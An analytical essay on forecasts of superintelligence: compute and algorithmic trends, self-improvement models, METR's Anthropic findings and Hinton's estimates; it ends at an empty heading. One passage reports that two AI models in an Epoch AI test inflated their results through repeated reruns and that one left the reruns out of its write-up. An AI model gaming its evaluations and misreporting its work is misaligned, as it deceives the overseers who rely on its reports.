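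Running a finished model also gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year, even if nobody spends more on hardware. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So even if only a few governments or companies could afford to run a superintelligence at first, many others might be able to before long.

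### Gains that appear only at large scale

The table treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware, which is probably wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution, and these explained less than a tenfold gain. Based on the literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of training compute, so small experiments miss most of it.

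*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parts for each word, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and four times as efficient in one of 10<sup>25</sup>. If researchers discover the method while runs are small and measure its benefit after runs have grown, they credit the method alone with a gain that also required more chips.

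Small-scale tests fit this account. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-1. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, closing the thousandfold gap with no growth in hardware would take about 11 years instead of 6.3. This estimate excludes methods and data that the leading companies keep secret, so progress at the frontier may be faster even at a fixed scale.

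The size of the error depends on how long researchers wait before they measure. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous one, which leaves little time for compute to grow. In his example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the new model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company tested the new methods at the old scale, it might find a 2.5-fold gain. The correction matters much more for estimates that span a decade, during which training compute grew by many orders of magnitude.

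### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Outsiders had little direct evidence of how fast the leading companies' methods were improving until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some of the company's internal measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use a model's ability to predict data as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety limits.

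The measurements cover "base models", which have finished pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. OpenAI tested 13 of them, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Each model's score is its loss, or log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

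| Base model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Most of these figures come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's post. The figure for the unreleased model comes from *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報). Each percentage is an average converted back into a probability.

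Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the data for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In this fit, the loss fell further in the nine months to November than in the three years before the break. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger multiple of compute.

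The factor of seven depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now puts it at four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article from a Swedish news site that has an editor review its work. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact of the measurement. That is possible, but the token change came two years before the break and would not easily explain it.

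The chart's biggest omission for a hardware forecast is compute. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP instead of the date on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms rather than bigger training runs. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that algorithmic progress is seven times faster.

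On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, part of the acceleration is catching up and should not continue. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

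#### Loss and ability

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's base models hardly improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products became far more useful. Much of the gain in usefulness came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for the reasoning model o3, although the two had about the same pretraining loss.

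In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among models with equally good base models, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast as among the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, a forecaster who tracked only pretraining loss might miss about half the progress.

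The reverse problem appeared in 2026, when loss fell sharply but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a matching break in trend. As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that gains in this skill can raise test scores without much change in loss.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate measured since February, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two or three months. At the earlier rate, it would take about a year and a half. It would take about six months at the average rate since GPT-3.5, which is the safest of the three rates to use if gw is right. None of these estimates gives a date for superintelligence, because nobody has shown which abilities appear at which log-perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky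 remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's scale the existing abilities would appear.

### Whether enough hardware already exists

If better methods keep reducing the compute needed, the world may already have enough hardware. By the simple lifetime estimate, a learning method as efficient as the brain's would need 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a human-level system. About 130 H100s could do this in three months, and thousands of organisations could afford them.

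On this view, the date depends on when someone discovers the method, so the formula for closing a hardware gap no longer applies. The wait could still be long. If the chance of discovery is 10% each year, the median wait is between six and seven years. At 5% it is 13 to 14 years, and at 2% it is about 34. These percentages are only illustrations, and chip sales can't be used to choose among them. If this view is right, a slowdown in chip production would offer little protection, because the discovery could come in any year.

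Its weakest point is the lifetime estimate, which is far too low if evolution did much of the training before birth. The brain's processing rate could also be much higher than Carlsmith's central figure. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's detailed simulations would take 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. If matching a brain takes that much, the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026 could match only about five brains.

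#### Discovery uses compute too

Finding out how to build a superintelligent system may take many chips, even if the finished system would need few. Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the research and development spending went to experiments, trial runs and unreleased models, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models.

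Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why researchers need so much. They come up with ideas and write the code, but they have to run tests to learn which ideas work. He uses a model in which:

**software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>**

Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. The labour can be human or AI. Tadepalli argues that, after accounting for the extra compute Anthropic probably gave its researchers, AI explains less than half of the company's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. The exponents in the equation are assumptions, although he says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

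OpenAI's budget shows that experiments are worth paying for, but not that discovery would stop without them. In 2017 Google researchers trained the larger of their original transformers on eight chips in three and a half days, and that design turned out to be one of the most important advances in the field. But they could not have learned its full value from a run of that size, because its advantage over older networks grows with compute. If a new method's benefits appear mainly at large scale, researchers may invent it with little compute and then abandon it because a small test was disappointing.

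Cunningham and colleagues also note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. If that continues, the waits in the lower rows of the effective-compute table would be longer than they appear. A forecaster who thinks existing hardware is sufficient still has to estimate how many more experiments are needed to learn how to use it.

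## From human-level AI to superintelligence: does hardware set the pace?

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, because machines as capable as human researchers could help design better machines. Each improved system would do more of the research, so the next improvement would come sooner. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the complete version of this loop, in which an AI develops its own successor without human help.

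The loop can begin while people still do much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic thinks this trend, if it goes far enough, leads to an AI that can build its own successor, but only "given enough compute". Much of the disagreement about the loop is over this compute requirement.

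The time it takes to reach superintelligence depends heavily on whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose AI's research ability doubles in the next 12 months, and that superintelligence takes ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. If every doubling takes 12 months, all ten take ten years. If each takes half as long as the one before, all ten take just under two years. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, because the remaining improvements are harder to find, all ten take about 26 years.

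When each doubling takes less time than the last, growth is hyperbolic and would mathematically become infinite at a finite date. The term "singularity" comes from this. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction usually slows growth in real systems long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

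AI could multiply the supply of research labour within months, while new data centres take years to build. The speed at which AI improves AI therefore depends on how much a company can achieve with far more labour and roughly the same compute.

Economists describe such relationships with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If the pace of research has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to compute, 1% more compute makes research about 0.5% faster, which means that the pace rises with the square root of compute. If labour matters equally, the result is a simpler version of Tadepalli's formula:

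**pace of research ∝ √(research labour × research compute)**

Quadrupling compute alone only doubles the pace of research, and making research ten times as fast takes a hundred times as much compute. The same is true of labour.

Cotra used this formula to estimate a tenfold speed-up for Anthropic's researchers. If AI speeds up only the algorithms and not the growth of training runs, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. By the square-root formula, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining the new pace raises the figure to about ten times. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would have to divide up and coordinate the work. Anthropic's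 staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The square-root formula implausibly implies that enough labour could make research arbitrarily fast on a fixed set of chips. A million researchers sharing one chip would spend most of their time waiting for results. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. The square-root formula has an elasticity of one, and above one, labour could eventually replace extra compute altogether. The table shows the pace of research as labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two mattered equally at the start.

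| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (square-root formula) | 3.2× | 32× | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.8× | 4× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

The rows hardly differ at ten times the labour. If Anthropic's researchers are ten times as productive and its algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, the speed-up could be near a limit of four times or have no limit. The present speed-up therefore can't show whether the loop will continue to superintelligence or stall for lack of chips.

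In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute from about a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their simpler model gave about 2.6, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. Their second model assumed that researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, so that each useful experiment needs more compute as models grow. The estimate then fell to about zero, at which extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more chips. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments on small models are informative.

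Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined 36 innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. This suggests that a shortage of chips would slow research without stopping it. But the compute needed for the more demanding innovations had been doubling every year, and a count of innovations gives minor adjustments and major discoveries equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the largest gains appear only at large scale.

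AI systems that do research also need chips to run. A company that uses half its compute to run them has only half left for their experiments, whereas human researchers need none to think. The formulas above leave this out, so the loop is somewhat slower than they imply.

### Three models of the transition

#### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built the loop into a forecast in 2023. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* keeps Cotra's assumption that an AI's abilities depend on the effective compute used to train it. In the model, as AI improves, it automates more of the economy's work, including chip and algorithm research, and companies invest more because AI earns more. Both speed up the growth of effective compute, which brings the next round of automation sooner.

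Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that AI able to do all of them would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth he expected for the 2020s, that increase would take about seven years. His median estimate was about three years because he expected growth to speed up during the transition.

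He thought the next step, from AI that can do every cognitive task to superintelligence, would probably take less than a year. One reason is that training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. To finish a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in a year, a developer needs chips that deliver about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. If a copy of the finished model runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, those chips can run about six million copies. The developer would then have a workforce far larger than today's AI research community as soon as training ended.

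In this model, hardware mostly determines when the loop starts and has much less effect on how long the last step takes. That result depends on how the dispute over labour and compute is resolved, because six million AI researchers would add a great deal of labour but no chips.

#### From AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues set no date for superintelligence. They discuss four routes from AGI that could operate at the same time: larger versions of the same systems, a new approach to AI, large groups of cooperating AIs, and recursive improvement. All four get easier as effective compute grows. If the tenfold yearly growth they estimate lasts until the end of the decade, effective compute will be about a thousand times what it is now. After ten years it would be ten billion times today's level, and for every copy of an AI that developers can run now, they could run ten billion, which is more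 than the number of people alive.

Under the strict definition used by Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated specialists. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, hardware that can run one expert-level AI becomes enough for 50,000 of them in under five years. More compute doesn't settle whether 50,000 copies would work together as well as 50,000 human experts. Genewein and colleagues also leave open how ability rises with effective compute. At the same growth rate, ability rises one step a year if each equal step takes ten times as much compute, but grows tenfold a year if it is proportional to compute. A forecaster who extends the compute trend still has to choose between these assumptions, and the choice matters more than the exact growth rate.

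#### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, looks for the point at which the loop starts to sustain itself. His test works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

**R = (boost that better AI gives to research × share of the boost that reaches the next system) ÷ rate at which progress gets harder**

When R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI, but the effects fade when R is below 1. Failed tests, a lack of compute for experiments, and human reviewers who can't keep up with AI-written research all reduce the share of potential improvements that reach the next generation.

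Extra money or chips can speed up research without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. A self-sustaining loop may also look like ordinary progress at first. Development time limits the pace too, because an improvement helps only once the next system is in use. If R is 2 and a development cycle takes half a year, gains can at most double every half year, however much research a company does in between.

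Burtsev ran the model with different strengths of feedback.

| Feedback from AI to AI research | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak (R always below 1) | 21 | 53 |
| Moderate (R briefly just above 1) | 13 | 12 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys that put AGI around 2050, and nobody has measured the strength of the feedback. Between the top and bottom rows, the wait for AGI shrinks by a factor of five, and the wait from AGI to superintelligence shrinks by a factor of 160. So two forecasters who roughly agree on when human-level AI will arrive can still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will.

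Cooperation between companies can also shorten the time to superintelligence. In one of Burtsev's examples, three developers each have an R below 1 but share improvements freely, so their combined R exceeds 1. They reach superintelligence 2.8 years after AGI, compared with 6.1 years for secretive companies, despite putting less effort into research.

The paper then adds a hardware limit. In the example, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much compute as AGI, and available compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28%. If the world has only just enough compute for AGI when AGI arrives, the wait for the hardware is:

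**ln(100) ÷ 0.25 = 4.6 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 18 years**

With moderate feedback, the software would be ready in 12 years, before the hardware, so hardware would set the pace. If the world had eight times as much compute as AGI needed, the hardware would be ready in ten years, and software would set the pace.

The hundredfold gap and the 28% growth rate are both assumptions, and the growth rate is far below anything seen recently.

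| Growth in compute | Wait for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| 1.28× a year (Burtsev's example) | 18 years |
| 1.5× (spending flat, chips improving) | 11 years |
| 2.5× (current growth in chip sales) | 5 years |
| 10× (effective compute) | 2 years |

A gap of 10,000 instead of 100 would double every wait in the table.

Eighteen years is therefore a reasonable figure only if chip supply almost stops growing and software stops improving, but a loop strong enough to produce superintelligence would be improving the software. Hardware could still set the pace of a transition that took five or ten years. Large data centres take up to two years to build, so a one-year transition would have to run almost entirely on chips that companies had already ordered, and it could happen only if those chips were enough.

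### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project simulates the feedback loop between AI capabilities and AI research to forecast dates. In each simulated period, effective compute determines how well AI can code and how good its "research taste" is, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. The results improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute for the next period. Automating coding alone has a limited effect because experiments still need chips.

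The forecasters use four milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
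- **Superintelligence:** an AI that is further ahead of the best humans than they are ahead of the median professional, by a factor of two.

TED-AI is what the group means by AGI when it compares its forecasts over time.

#### How the forecasts moved

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
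| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts, mainly because of new measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for an Automated Coder from doing three-year tasks with 80% reliability to doing one-year tasks. Both forecasters' median dates for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

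By August, the forecasters had come to distrust task length as a guide, because nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added two other methods, one based on AI revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters prefer the uplift method, and a simplified version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

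The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from AI at four times on average, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in its experiments, but believed this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about mid-2029.

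All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat reassuring, but their ranges remained wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029. The August version of the model also took into account that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms, which made the fastest transitions less likely.

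#### The November revision

On 10 November 2026, less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change to their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

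These forecasts assume no large, deliberate slowdown in development like the one governments impose in the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

The main reason for the revision was METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about 1.9 times its old pace and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model. The forecasters put this effect five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August they had judged that events were moving at 70 to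 90% of the scenario's speed.

They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
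| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use the same company's data over much the same period. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early. The February date comes from a small group of simulations, most of which assume AI already has better research taste than the other methods do. That date moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, to match the likely path over the year. However, most of the straight-line methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make the date earlier.

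The revision also includes a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. That result holds only if software can improve itself without more hardware, so it isn't evidence that hardware doesn't matter.

### How good is the evidence for 2027?

#### What METR measured

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have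 been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The November forecasts are sensitive to these choices. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of it, AI has raised the pace by a factor of only 1.3. If Tadepalli is right that AI explains less than half of the acceleration, the factor is below 1.45 even with METR's main estimate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. A result of 1.3 would have justified a modest revision, but Kokotajlo moved his date by more than a year based on a result of 1.7.

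METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, a possibility that OpenAI's pretraining-loss data left open. But METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. The benchmarks also contain mostly well-specified tasks, many of which the best models can already do.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence, and METR says much of it was open to several interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which a forecaster would need to work out how much AI had sped up the research itself.

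*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. The best available evidence on whether chips limit AI research at a leading company is therefore METR's conclusion, without the analysis behind it. That conclusion deserves some weight because METR takes no payment from Anthropic and had little reason to exaggerate. However, it covers only one year, and the limits in the elasticity table would mostly take effect later.

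#### Epoch AI's test of independent research

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested for Epoch AI whether AI could make a discovery of its own. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave two models that had never seen it, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method by as much as the human-invented one did.

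Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of its gain on a generous reading, but the model's method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. If people have to check every AI result this carefully, their time becomes a bottleneck even when chips are plentiful, and, in Burtsev's terms, less of the gain reaches the next system.

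Two newer models had probably seen the human technique in training, so they only had to carry it out. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of it, while Fable 5.1 gave up on rebuilding it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so carrying out the idea was evidently difficult too.

This does not contradict METR's finding, because the two results measure different things. AI can make researchers many times faster by writing code, running tests and analysing data while people decide what to try. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A superhuman AI researcher needs the ability that Owen and Bye tested, and the public evidence of that ability from October falls far short of what the 2027 forecast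 requires.

The test also covered only one technique, and the two models that had to invent something are already out of date. Owen and Bye think recent models would score far better than those of a year earlier, so a repeat in early 2027 would be better evidence about the forecast than the first test. A more recent result also counts against imminent full automation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

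#### People as the bottleneck

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that even fully automating research tasks would cause a sudden change. A year ago, many people expected software output to surge once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep doing the essential, hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also worries that researchers who all use similar AI models will end up with similar ideas.

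The comparison with software is weak in one respect. A software company depends on customers, who take time to adopt new products, while an AI company that improves its own training methods can use them itself and measure the gain directly. If METR is right, this has already made a difference, since Anthropic's models have been improving faster. But Narayanan's argument applies well to the last few tasks. If AI speeds up 90% of the work without limit and people still do the other 10% at their old pace, research becomes at most ten times as fast, which would be an enormous change but still fall short of a superhuman AI researcher.

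Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down. His estimate seems a better reading of the public evidence than a confident forecast of 2027. METR's finding justifies earlier dates than the forecasters gave in August, but forecasting a jump from 1.7 times the old pace to full automation relies on data that only Anthropic and METR have seen, and on AI soon learning to do the kind of research it failed at in October.

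## Geoffrey Hinton's estimates and the reasons behind them

Geoffrey Hinton gives his estimates as round numbers in lectures and interviews, unlike the AI Futures Project, which derives its dates from a published model. People repeat his numbers because of his standing. He helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

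### What he said and when

The table keeps Hinton's own description of each event where possible, because he was not always forecasting the same thing.

| When he said it | What he expected | How long it would take | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Advanced AI | "No sooner than 2070" | 2070 or later |
| Before 2023, as he recalled in May 2023 | AI "smarter than people" | "30 to 50 years or even longer" | 2050s to 2070s, or later |
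| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | "Digital intelligence overtaking us" | 5 to 20 years | 2028–2043 |
| October 2023 | AI that may "reason better than us" | 5 years | 2028 |
| February 2024 | AI smarter than people | Even odds within 20 years | 50% by 2044 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 or less | 2029–2044, perhaps by 2035 |
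| January 2026 | AI smarter than people | About 10 years | About 2036 |
| May 2026 | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within 10 years | By 2036 |
| May 2026 | AI on a level with Einstein | About 20 years | By about 2046 |
| October 2026 | Time left "to adapt" to "alien beings" | "A couple of years" | 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI smarter than people | Perhaps within 10 years | By 2036 |

Hinton gave his 2015 estimate to the New Yorker and recalled his old view of "30 to 50 years" in the New York Times interview that announced his departure from Google. Days later he posted the range of 5 to 20 years on Twitter, adding that he held it "without much confidence". He gave the even odds in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford.

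Hinton made his biggest revision in early 2023, when he brought his forecast forward by decades within a few months. His range that year was 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. In April 2025 he gave 4 to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044, which is a year later, though the news site PPC Land described it as a significant acceleration. The more important change in April 2025 was that he saw a "good chance" of ten years or less, which means by 2035. Fourteen months earlier he had given only even odds by 2044.

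Since then Hinton has kept saying ten years. Counted from April 2025 that means 2035, and counted from November 2026 it means late 2036, so the date has moved later by about as much time as has passed. He may not have meant to delay his forecast, because "perhaps within ten years" sets only a rough outer limit, and someone could say it while expecting superintelligence in three years or in nine. The phrase doesn't give a median. In the table, only the Romanes Lecture does.

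Hinton's October 2026 figure is a deadline for people to act, not a forecast of superintelligence by 2028. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes him as telling the Guardian that "we only have a couple of years to adapt". A week earlier, in an interview summarised by the Chinese site Huxiu, he had given governments a similar period, perhaps one or two years, to prepare regulation and safety tests. Both deadlines would have to fall before superintelligence arrived, and a month later he was still talking about ten years for AI to become smarter than people.

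His reason for the short deadline was that AI is beginning to help develop its own successors. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he had joined Yoshua Bengio, another neural-network pioneer, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Hinton had also given GPT an idea for an algorithm that he'd had thirty years earlier. Within minutes it designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results, work that used to take about a week. He still had to choose the problem and interpret the answer.

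### Ten years against eighteen months

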